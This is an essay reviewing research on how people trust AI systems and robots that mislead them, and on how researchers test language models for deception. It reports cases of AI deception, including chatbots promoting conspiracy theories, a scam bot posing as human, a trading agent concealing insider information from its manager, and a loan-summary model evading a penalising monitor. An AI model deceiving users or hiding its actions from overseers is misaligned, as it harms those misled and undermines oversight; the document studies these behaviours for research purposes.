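Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people asked for the advice or it appeared automatically. Without money at stake, participants with the AI got 9.2 per cent of the questions right, compared with 27.5 per cent for those without it. The AI must therefore have led some people to answer incorrectly when they would have been right on their own. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

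The risk of losing money helped a little. People who faced it asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was wrong. But the participants didn't know it was wrong, since nobody told them whether their answers were right, and a person whose chatbot usually gives good answers might reasonably expect one here. The experiments show that people fail to notice when an AI has moved outside what it knows, but not that deferring to it is unreasonable in general. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test an AI that is usually right. Some newer models also often answered most of the questions correctly.

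### Following advice one does not trust

Those participants never learned the right answers, so they had little chance to adjust their trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people do learn them. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

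| Experiment and final question | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers marked after each conversation; participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Answers not marked; participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Answers marked; participant confident and correct | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Answers not marked; participant confident and correct | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

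Without marking, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In the last row, the always-wrong adviser was slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People noticed some of the falsehoods. On questions they felt sure about, they resisted false arguments more than true ones. But they did not then become more sceptical of the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

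When answers were marked, participants whose adviser had always been wrong reported little trust in it but often still relied on it. They rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 per cent of them had just followed it on the final question. Their average confidence in their own answer at the start of that question was only about 21 per cent, so many may have followed advice they doubted because they had nothing better to go on. But there were only two options, so the adviser's four wrong answers in a row were a good reason to choose the one it didn't recommend. The participants had no money at stake, however, and might have thought harder if they had.

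*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) reports that people's stated trust in an AI system broadly matched how often they followed its advice. The two measures can also diverge, so researchers who want to know about both should measure both.

### When trust rises as people are misled

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. A separate fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

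| Study and model | Participants | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

A fourth study tested four newer models with 1,272 participants. When instructed to, three of the models also raised belief substantially, by 16 to 23 points. The other model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

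In the first study, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people the model had argued into believing a theory, and by 0.37 among those it had argued out of one. The difference is small (0.09 standard deviations, p = .028), and the researchers had not preregistered the comparison. A difference of the same size in the second study was not statistically significant (p = .078). One passage that pools all four studies reports higher trust among people argued out of a theory, which contradicts the paper's abstract. We therefore cannot safely conclude that misleading people wins more trust than informing them.

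The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that being misled did not stop people's trust from rising. In the first study, participants also thought the model arguing for the theory made stronger arguments than the one arguing against it and was no more biased. This may be partly because it agreed with a suspicion they already had. Costello and colleagues also found that most of the claims used to promote the theories were accurate, so someone who checked each one could still have come away with a false belief. People who initially trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued.

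Trust in a deceiver can also grow over several days. In August 2026, Prada reported in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* that a chatbot had won more trust than human scammers in a simulated romance scam. The figures match those from an experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was a program built on two language models and instructed to deny being an AI. The program added typing errors and delays to look human. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' handbooks, and on the seventh day both asked the volunteer to install a harmless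 app.

Volunteers gave the program higher overall trust scores than the human partner (p = .007). Some 46 per cent (about ten people) installed the program's app, compared with 18 per cent (about four) for the human partner's. The largest differences were in emotional trust and sense of connection, and one volunteer called the program "a very good listener". The difference in how reliable the partners seemed was not statistically significant.

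The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues note that real scammers have months of practice. The human and AI partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which may account for part of the difference. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and those who stayed may have enjoyed the conversations more. The experiment can't establish how much better machines are at fraud, but it shows that people trusted a partner that was lying to them about what it was.

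A trust questionnaire therefore cannot show that trust is deserved. It measures people's perceptions, which are what a deceiver manipulates. Ratings were high both in the LSAT experiment, where the help improved people's answers, and in the scam experiment, where the identity was false. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs evidence about the machine as well as its users. A company that reports rising trust in its product has shown only that people like it more or feel safer using it.

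### Mistakes, deception and motive

Most of these experiments were designed to study errors, whatever their cause. The model fabricated the film answers without being told to mislead, and the wrong puzzle answers were ordinary failures. The conspiracy and scam experiments involved instructions to mislead, but they had no comparison group in which a model made the same false statements by mistake.

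Researchers fix where the planted errors appear, but a deceptive system could place its errors where users are least likely to check. The experiments may therefore understate the harm a deceptive system could do with the same error rate.

People have trouble telling whether an AI adviser's false statements are accidental errors or the result of instructions to mislead. Jones and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with each explanation. For the adviser that had always been wrong, average agreement was 5.7 out of 7 for error and 5.9 for instructions. The researchers had instructed this adviser to argue for the false answers, and the model could have answered correctly if asked.

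Most of the experiments were also short. Participants answered six or ten questions or held a few conversations in one sitting, and even the scam experiment lasted only a week. Someone who has used the same assistant for a year may have learned where it fails, or may have stopped checking it.

To test whether people can take a machine's motive into account, researchers would need to vary what participants know about it while keeping the advice equally accurate. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. In the study, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Some used an ordinary chat window, while others saw labels identifying the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. Those who saw the labels moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's objective, and rated it as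 less ethical, less reliable and less well-intentioned.

The labels revealed both the chatbot's tactics and its motive, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of knowing the motive. Because no group saw similar warnings about an honest chatbot, it is also hard to tell whether the labels improved people's judgement or just made them more suspicious. General suspicion is plausible. In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025), telling people that a vehicle's external display might deceive them lowered their trust in it, whether or not it deceived them.

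*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a study by Farmer and Harding in which explicit signs of a profit motive could reduce what people would pay for products recommended by an AI, relative to human recommendations. But willingness to pay does not measure whether people can tell good recommendations from bad ones.

A more direct test could use a shopping assistant that is right on 70 per cent of questions. For half the participants, its errors would be random, and for the other half they would all favour one brand. Within each half, some people would be told that the brand pays the assistant's maker, and the rest would not. If the information helps people calibrate their trust, they should become more doubtful of recommendations for that brand and continue to follow the others. If they reject all the assistant's advice equally, the warning has also led them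 to reject good advice.

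## How people react when a machine deceives them

Some researchers study deception directly, in experiments where a machine deceives people and in surveys where people read about a machine that deceives. A person in an experiment may never find out about the deception, whereas a survey respondent knows about it from the start.

### Bots that pass as people

Google's Duplex, a program that books restaurant tables by telephone, drew criticism because its "ums" and "ahs" let it pass for a human caller. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) measured what might be lost by telling people they are dealing with a program. The researchers recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate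 than if both defect. About half played with another person and half with a bot. The researchers told some people in each group the truth about their partner and told others the opposite.

Counting all rounds, whatever people believed about their partner, they cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with humans. The bot's algorithm rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection. Cooperation with it stayed steady as a result, while cooperation between humans declined. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they knew their partner was a bot. A bot posing as a human therefore received more cooperation than a real human did, while an openly declared bot received less for much of the game.

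Whether a partner was labelled a bot or a human made no significant difference in the first round. From the second round on, people cooperated less with a supposed bot than with a supposed human, even when both had made the same moves. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues then told another 190 people that players do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this had essentially no effect.

Part of the penalty may come from the bot's algorithm. When partners defected, the bot's expectations fell, and it became less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Bots identified as bots met more defection, which lowered their expectations further. A more persistent algorithm might have recovered some of the loss.

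The researchers themselves lied in this experiment, and they did not report how people felt on learning the truth. The result therefore measures only what a successful deception gains. The deception probably did not cost the players money, since those who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58).

The more recent romance-scam experiment by Gressel and colleagues supports this, since volunteers trusted a program posing as a person more than they trusted a real person. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been a program, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. This suggests that the conversations had contained clues, although picking out the program after being told there was one is much easier than becoming suspicious unprompted.

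### A car that gives false signals for safety

In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Linkun Liu, Jian Sun and Ye Tian studied a driver turning left across the path of an automated car. Such turns are dangerous when both vehicles hesitate or both go. The automated car's external display shows a green arrow for "I want to yield" or a red one for "I want to proceed first".

Some false signals could, in theory, make the turn safer. Suppose the car means to go first but shows the green arrow. The other driver then expects it to slow down and reach the crossing point later, so if she has decided to wait anyway, she will brake harder. The opposite false signal makes a driver who is going first speed up and clear the crossing point sooner. Using video of 484 real encounters at a junction in Shanghai, Liu and colleagues calculated that a false signal would have improved safety in 40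 of them.

A driver who believes the green arrow may turn in front of a car that is not going to stop. To avoid this, the car must predict what the driver will do, but the researchers' best model predicted the outcome correctly in only 83 per cent of cases.

The researchers tested the idea on 24 licensed drivers aged 21 to 27 in a virtual-reality simulator. Every driver made the turn with no display, with a truthful display and with one that gave false information when the model recommended deception. Half of the drivers were warned beforehand that the display might give false information.

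| | Trust in the truthful display (0–10) | Trust in the display that might lie (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers without a warning | 8.25 | 8.08 |
| Drivers with a warning | 5.17 | 4.58 |

The warning lowered the display's rating by three points or more, while the false signals made little difference. The drivers apparently couldn't tell when the signals were false, so those who had been warned also gave the accurate display lower ratings.

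The safety benefit of lying was small. Among the unwarned drivers, the two vehicles passed the crossing point an average of 2.80 seconds apart without a display, 3.27 with the truthful display and 3.40 with the one that might lie. Most of the improvement came from having a display at all. Liu and colleagues point out that six of the twelve unwarned drivers left a longer gap with the display that might lie than with the truthful one, but chance alone would produce about half.

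When the display was truthful, warned drivers left longer gaps than unwarned ones. But the two vehicles took longer to get through the junction than they did with unwarned drivers or with no display. These results are tentative because each group had only twelve drivers, but they suggest that when people know a machine sometimes lies for their benefit, its true messages also become less useful.

### Deception as a joke

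Turkish ice-cream sellers tease customers by offering a cone on a long rod and pulling it away. For *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that did the same with a toy cone. They recruited 91 people but lost one person's data to an equipment failure. Each participant received the cone twice, once directly and once after five tricks, with the order of the two handovers chosen at random. Nobody knew in advance that the robot would tease them.

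People found the robot's teasing tricks more enjoyable and engaging than the plain handover. They rated the teasing robot as more competent, but also as less reliable, less safe and less trustworthy on moral questions.

The robot always handed over the cone in the end, and people could see each trick as it happened, so the results provide little evidence about how people react to lies that stay hidden. But they show that people can enjoy a deception, know it is harmless and still trust the machine less.

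### Apologies after a lie

*Lying About Lying* (2023), by Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard, reports one of the few experiments on repairing trust after a robot lies. In a driving simulation, 341 people online and 20 in a laboratory took a dying friend to hospital. A robotic assistant said it had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival, they learned that there had been no police. The assistant then gave one of five responses, ranging from no apology to an apology that admitted the lie and explained it.

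No response fully restored trust. The most effective was a plain "I'm sorry" that did not admit deception. Among the responses that admitted it, the most effective was one in which the assistant said it had feared the driver would speed.

The plain apology probably worked because people assume that a robot that gives false information has malfunctioned. If so, the apology repaired trust by leaving that false belief uncorrected. A company that acted on this result would train its machines to apologise vaguely, and its users would trust the machines more than they should.

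In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), a robot broke a promise to its human opponent in a competitive game and then tried to repair the damage. The 82 participants were more likely to retaliate when the breach concerned the robot's integrity rather than its competence and the robot denied it.

Most other research on trust repair concerns mistakes. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. It also cites a study in which an apology helped after a failure that people blamed on incompetence. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested all four responses with a robot that failed repeatedly. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three failures, none of the responses had fully repaired people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. Denials did worst, and the other three did about equally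 well.

Promising not to repeat a failure is risky because the robot may fail again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an experiment in which trust fell further when the robot broke such a promise than when it had said nothing about its first failure. The paper also reports that detailed explanations restore trust better than general acknowledgements.

These findings may not apply to lies. A detailed explanation of a mistake gives the user some reason to think the machine or its maker has found the fault. But if the machine lied, the explanation comes from the same source as the lie, so the user needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a record of what the machine computed when it misled her.

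### A survey of deception at work

In the survey *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi and colleagues asked Americans about deception in five jobs: secretary, marketing expert, lawyer, drug-company spokesperson and government spokesperson. They recruited 810 people online and kept the 424 who passed the attention checks. Each participant read all five stories, and the deceiver was either a human in every story or an AI in every story. The deception benefited the participant, misled the participant for someone else's benefit, or involved only other people.

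In the marketing story, the deceiver deliberately uses many people's mistaken belief that a quarter is larger than a third to make an offer look like better value than a competitor's, without giving any false information. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how permissible such behaviour was, how much they would trust the deceiver in general, how willing they would be to acquire its services and how responsible each party was.

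Participants' ratings of permissibility, trust and willingness to buy did not differ significantly between human and AI deceivers. The estimated difference in trust was 0.01 points, with a margin of error of about 0.4, so the survey rules out a large difference in these stories. However, participants assigned about half a point less responsibility to whoever benefited when the deceiver was an AI. This may be because they were asked about the machine's developers only in the AI version, which gave them another party to blame.

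Every agent in the survey deceived someone, and no participant rated an honest one, so the results can't show how much deception reduces trust. For example, if people would trust an honest human more than an honest AI, equal trust in a deceptive human and a deceptive AI would mean that deception had reduced trust in the human more.

Trust also did not differ significantly between cases where the agent deceived the participant and cases where it deceived somebody else. This would be surprising in real life, where people usually mind being the victim. Perhaps participants judged the stories as descriptions of jobs and did not imagine themselves being misled.

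Some claims in the paper's text are not supported by its results table. The text states that politically conservative people trusted deceivers more, but the table shows no significant link (the estimate is slightly negative). Trust in deceivers was significantly linked to religiosity and self-rated social status. The discussion also states that participants held AI deceivers less responsible than human ones, but that difference was not significant. The sample leaned religious and conservative and was not representative of the United States.

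### Which deceptions people reject

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) tested Danaher's three kinds of robot deception on 498 people, each of whom read one story. In the first, a care robot lies to an elderly woman about her late husband to spare her distress. In the second, a housekeeping robot in a holiday rental secretly records the guests. In the third, a robot in a home-goods shop expresses pain while helping a colleague move something heavy.

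| Story | Kind of deception | Average approval (−100 to 100) | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Said that nobody but the robot deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about Maria's husband | External state | 22.7 | 62.4 | 79% |
| Secret recording | Hidden state | −74.6 | 78.3 | 20% |
| Expression of pain | Superficial state | −39.3 | 60.4 | 75% |

The ratings support Danaher's view that hidden state deception is the most troubling. Most people who read about the recording also blamed someone besides the robot, usually the owner or manager of the property. But the ratings count against the view that superficial state deception is usually not deception. On average, people found the robot's display of pain about as deceptive as the lie to Maria, and they disapproved of it. They were also no more likely to be unsure whether it was deceptive, although philosophers disagree about that.

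People judged the lie to Maria to be fairly deceptive but still, on average, approved of it. When asked how they would justify it, many mentioned preventing harm or sparing her feelings. Only 10 people said that nothing could justify it, compared with 58 for the recording and 38 for the expression of pain. Approval of the lie varied widely, however, and many people objected to it even though the average was mildly positive.

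Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so the ratings may reflect the motives in the stories as much as the kinds of deception. People might approve of hidden state deception if a care robot hid a fall detector to protect a proud patient. A robot that lied to Maria to sell her something would presumably be rated much lower.

*AI-washing* (2025) compared reactions to firms that concealed their use of AI with reactions to firms that falsely claimed to use it. The 401 participants reported these average feelings of betrayal:

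| | Firm says it uses AI | Firm says it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses AI | 5.06 | 5.51 |
| Firm does not use AI | 5.20 | 4.37 |

Firms that falsely claimed to use AI caused no significantly greater sense of betrayal than firms that truthfully claimed to use it. Firms that concealed their use of AI scored well above firms that truthfully said they used none. But firms that used AI openly already scored 5.06 for betrayal, so more than half of that gap may reflect dislike of the AI itself.

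### Where experiments and surveys agree and clash

People in both kinds of study penalised openness about using AI. They cooperated less with a declared bot, and felt more betrayed by a firm that admitted using AI than by one that truthfully denied it. A company therefore has a motive to hide its use of AI. The surveys suggest that customers will disapprove more strongly if they find out, but the motive remains as long as discovery is unlikely.

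Both methods also show that liking or approving of a deception is different from trusting the deceiver. People enjoyed the ice-cream robot while trusting it less, and approved of the lie to Maria while calling it deceptive. A company that measures only customer satisfaction would miss the loss of trust.

The studies disagree most clearly on whether people treat machines and humans differently. Participants in the workplace survey trusted human and AI deceivers equally, but players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated less with a partner they believed to be a bot. Both results could be right. The players didn't know of any deception by their partner, so their behaviour reflected what they expected of bots in general. The survey respondents knew that the agent was a deceiver, and this may have mattered more to them than whether it was a machine. Testing this explanation would require adding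 honest agents to the survey, which had none.

People's stated objections to deception don't always match their behaviour. Rosero and colleagues found that people disapproved of a robot that faked pain, but Sarkadi and colleagues describe a long-term study in which a robot's deceptive displays of emotion did not affect older adults' attachment to it. That study was small, and people can become attached to a robot even if they would condemn its behaviour when asked. Attitudes can also shift with experience. Sarkadi and colleagues cite work by Johnathan Mell and others in which people became more willing to let an agent deceive on their behalf after a tough negotiation.

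Surveys are better evidence of which practices would anger people if made public, while experiments are better evidence of what a deceiver can get away with before then. A regulator who relied only on behaviour might see people cooperating with hidden bots and conclude that the bots do no harm.

### The dispute over prosocial deception

Some researchers think machines should sometimes deceive people for the good of those people or of the group. The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell argued in 2017 that robots need this ability to live among people. As Rosero and colleagues explain the argument, honesty is a standing norm that a more important norm can override. Someone might praise a depressed friend's bad haircut because supporting the friend matters more than being honest about the haircut. A robot that could never deceive would break other norms that people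 care about.

Isaac and Bridewell's proposal requires a machine that can tell prosocial goals from malicious ones, which they prefer to a fixed rule against deception. The marketing story shows one weakness of such a rule, because a ban on false statements would allow the advertisement. A machine that judged its own goals could recognise that the advertisement exploits people, but it could also judge those goals wrongly or in its maker's favour.

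Sætra discusses a medical example from the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues, in which a deceptive robot might be better at persuading a patient with Alzheimer's disease to accept proper treatment. Arkin and colleagues propose that deception is most warranted when the robot and the person depend heavily on each other and their interests conflict most. This rule may identify when deception would be useful, but the person also has the most reason to object when their interests conflict strongly with the robot's. Even in the Alzheimer's example, someone other than the patient has decided which treatment is proper.

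Sætra accepts that white lies can be kind but argues that they still do harm. If a man always tells his partner that her outfit looks good, she can no longer rely on his opinion of her outfits, though she may trust him as much as ever about other things. Machines could have the same effect on a much larger scale. People use eye contact and facial expressions to help decide whom to trust, and these signals stop being useful evidence if robots produce them to influence people.

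Sætra describes two ways the damage could spread, both of which need research. People who discover that a robot has deceived them may become less trusting of robots, and perhaps of other people too. More slowly, a society in which deceivers exploit sociable people may come to reward those who respond less to social cues, though this would be very hard to test. The driving experiment gives limited support to the first possibility, since a warning about false signals reduced drivers' trust in true ones. It did not measure whether the drivers also became warier of other people.

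Research on human lies suggests why defenders and critics of prosocial deception reach different conclusions. Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer found in 2015 that prosocial lies increased trust in the liar's goodwill but reduced trust in the liar's honesty, so both sides can cite the result.

The machine's purpose determines which effect matters more. A companion robot may need its user to believe that it means well, whereas a medical adviser is of little use if its user doubts what it says. A general-purpose chatbot does both jobs, so a comforting lie in one conversation could make a user doubt a diagnosis in the next. The user could also trust the chatbot's goodwill too much, because a kind lie, like a robot's display of affection, may serve only to keep customers.

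Consent would answer part of the objection, but as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out, a bot can't ask a person for permission to pass as human without giving itself away. They suggest that people might instead agree to a general policy, as orchestras agreed to hold auditions behind a screen so that juries would not know a player's sex. Nature Middle East (2019) quotes the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, who is more cautious and hopes for a default right to know, at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

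The comparison with auditions is flawed because the jury knows that the screen hides the performer's identity, whereas a bot that passes as human gives its partner a false belief. A closer equivalent would be to tell all players that their partner may be a person or a program, without saying which. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues gave every player a definite label for their partner, so their experiment can't show whether the bots would keep their advantage if players were told this instead.

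## Tests for deception in AI models and records of their use

In most experiments on people, the researchers already know whether the machine is misleading anyone, but users of commercial chatbots do not. Researchers test how a model behaves, usually in invented situations where they control its information and incentives. Journalists, companies and outside investigators also record what models do in practice. These records describe harm outside the laboratory but seldom show why the machine caused it. Tests are better for finding causes, although a model may treat an invented situation as fiction.

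### How a test is built

A test for deception must distinguish a lie from a mistake, so it isn't enough to check a model's answers against the facts. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a sales chatbot will deceive people about a used car. She could proceed in three steps:

1. She establishes what the chatbot takes to be true. She gives it the car's history, which includes a crash, and asks in a neutral conversation whether the car has ever crashed. It replies that it has.
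2. She gives it a reason to mislead by instructing it to earn as much commission as possible.
3. She poses as a buyer, asks the same question again and compares the two answers.

If the chatbot now denies the crash, it is unlikely to be ignorant of it, because it gave the right answer before. MASK, a benchmark that Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, uses such contradictions to measure how readily models lie. The AI company xAI uses MASK to help manage the risks of its models.

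A deception detector is a tool that would raise an alarm when an AI model tries to mislead someone. To learn whether one works, researchers need some cases they can confidently label deceptive and others they can confidently label honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind conclude in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough of either.

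### Beliefs that change with the prompt

The tester's comparison is valid only if changing the chatbot's instructions doesn't change what it takes to be true. Smith and colleagues found a case where the instructions probably did change this. In the standing instructions that precede a conversation, they told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, and Gemini then called itself Qwen. A tester who knew how Gemini normally answers would score this as a lie.

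Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and stopped only when the researchers presented convincing evidence against the claim or used prompts designed to override its instructions. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The researchers concluded that the original instruction had changed what the model took to be true, which would make its answer an honest mistake. Obedience could also explain the answer, but a model that was only obeying should have kept up the pretence just as firmly.

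Researchers can't look up a model's beliefs, so they infer them from behaviour, which requires some idea of the model's goals. Anyone who knows that a dog is hungry can work out where it thinks the food is by watching where it goes. With a language model, researchers are unsure about both the goals and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two would fit the same answer.

A chatbot that only converses is especially hard to interpret because testers can compare its statements only with its other statements. If it contradicts itself, they have to guess which statement it "meant". When a man says a safe is empty but keeps guarding it, his actions show that he is lying. Smith and colleagues therefore see some promise in testing agents, models that carry out tasks such as writing and running software, because an agent's actions can conflict with what it says.

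### Lying in character

Testers usually give a model a reason to mislead by writing it a role in a story. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. Only the agent knows that something has gone wrong, and the president asks whether the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would score as dishonest. It also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would.

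The model may have been playing a part, like an actor speaking false lines, rather than deceiving anyone. To see how realistic the MASK prompts were, Smith and colleagues asked several of Google's models whether they would expect to see them in real use. All except the smaller model Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts written by real developers. When asked to guess who had written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or an engineer. But the questions may have suggested that something was artificial, so these answers don't prove that the model treated the story as fiction while playing its part.

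Some apparent lies are attempts to follow awkward instructions. In an early version of another test, a user said that a correct answer would help with a dangerous project and demanded a one-letter reply. The testers counted a wrong letter as deception. Gemma often gave a wrong letter but then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, so its answer was unlikely to deceive the user.

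Role-play excuses a false statement only if the listener knows about the role. A company that gives its sales chatbot a name and a commission has also assigned it a role, but the buyer hasn't seen the instructions. A model that lies readily in character could therefore be dangerous in such a product even if it has no intention to mislead. The White House test is weaker evidence of what the model would do in a role it took to be real.

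### Reflex or strategy

A false statement that somebody believes may still be only a reflex. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude, and would play differently if she expected something else. Smith and colleagues reserve the term "strategic deception" for cases like the poker player's.

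Many cases are hard to place on this scale. A dog that whines at the door and then runs off to play may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or may only have learned that whining opens doors. One test is to see whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, which would suggest a habit.

Smith and colleagues describe a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a second program penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language, which the second program did not penalise. It might have planned this, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. In both cases the applicants suffer the same harm, and on the functional account the summaries are deceptive if training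 preserved this way of writing because it misled the program. But a habit is likely to appear mainly in situations like those that produced it, whereas a model that plans could find new ways to mislead.

The reasoning that many models write out before answering can help to distinguish the two. A written plan to mislead someone is fairly clear evidence of strategy. But if researchers collect only examples with such written evidence, a detector could do well in tests by recognising incriminating sentences and still miss a model that deceives without writing any.

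### Two coins and four mistakes

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows that a deceptive-looking answer is weak evidence of deception. Suppose a program flips one coin to answer whether it will trade on insider information, and another to answer whether it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of its runs, it will say that it will trade and won't admit it. A researcher who judged only by these answers would call the program deceitful in those runs, although it never chooses silence in order to mislead anyone. If each coin were weighted to give the incriminating answer 80 per cent of the time, the figure would rise to 64 per cent, still without any intent to mislead.

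A language model scores each possible next word, or piece of a word, based on the text so far. The software then picks one, usually by a random draw that favors higher scores, and adds it to the text before the model scores the next one. The model can therefore give a false answer even when it scores the true one highest.

Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows, with intent both to mislead and to achieve an objective, which may come from someone else. This is a form of the intentional account. Shkolnikov then identifies four mistakes that researchers make when they infer such deceit from behaviour:

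| Mistake | What the researchers observe | What they wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | A model reports a choice it made earlier, or its reason | The choice or reason existed before anyone asked |
| Selection misattribution | A model gives a false answer | It scored the false answer above the true one |
| Utility misattribution | A model scores a false answer above the true one | It does so because of what it gains by misleading someone |
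| Emergence misattribution | A model misleads someone to some advantage | It developed the strategy itself, rather than taking it from its instructions or training |

Shkolnikov tested for each mistake with two models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so he could read the scores they gave to possible answers before the software picked one. Here, a model "prefers" an answer if it gives that answer the higher score.

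### A secret that did not exist

In the first experiment, Shkolnikov showed the models ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. Until that question, the text was the same in every run. Since a model's state depends only on the text so far, it could not have held a different secret in each run, so it produced a choice only when he asked for it.

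When the instructions stated the secret choice instead, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent, so they could retain a choice once it was set. Earlier researchers had questioned a model repeatedly about such a secret and interpreted its changing answers as changing beliefs. Shkolnikov found similar drift when no secret had been set, but almost none when the instructions stated one.

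This creates a problem for testers who ask a model afterwards what it really thought. The question becomes part of the text, so the answer reflects the model's state after the question. A contradiction between two answers is therefore weak evidence that the model knew the truth when it gave the first. Testers can avoid much of this problem by giving the model the fact beforehand, as with the car's history.

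### False answers that the model did not prefer

In the second experiment, Shkolnikov put a factual record in the text, such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and asked whether it contained more than five. The software that randomly picks the model's words sometimes chose the false answer even when the model gave the true one a higher score. In situations where a false answer was possible, about one answer in five was false. There were only 123 such situations out of 480 for Gemma and 31 out of 480 for Qwen, because the rules for picking words usually excluded the lower-scoring answer. If the one-in-five rate applied to each model, random picking would have produced false answers in about 5 per cent of all Gemma's situations and 1 per cent of Qwen's.

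Chance of this kind can't explain high rates of apparent deception on its own, but it could explain an occasional lie in a long series of tests. Testers who see only a model's answers should therefore repeat each question many times. If 95 of 100 answers are truthful, the other five may be due to chance alone.

### Whether the listener already knows

The third experiment comes closest to showing deception. It adapts a test by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played a trading agent that received an insider tip, traded on it and later hid this from its manager. In Shkolnikov's version, the manager, Amy, asked whether the agent had received non-public information before the announcement. Some prompts stated that Amy already knew about the tip, and others that she knew only what the agent reported. The agent's pay-off did not depend on its answer.

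This resembles the check with the sceptical dog owner. A model that denied the tip out of habit should do so whatever Amy knew. But both models preferred concealment more when she did not know:

| How the question was framed | Gemma: increase in preference for concealment | Qwen: increase in preference for concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Positively | 59 percentage points | 25 points |
| Negatively | 8 points | 1 point |
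| Average | 33 points | 13 points |

The models' preference for the misleading answer was therefore affected by what the recipient knew. The effect's size varied greatly with the framing, and for Qwen it nearly vanished when the question was negative. A follow-up on how the prompt described Amy's beliefs was inconclusive.

The model's answer could also be explained without a wish to mislead Amy. In human writing, people seldom deny something to a person who already knows it, and a model trained on that writing would probably learn this pattern. Amy's knowledge would still affect the answer, but the model would be continuing a story plausibly rather than pursuing an aim of its own.

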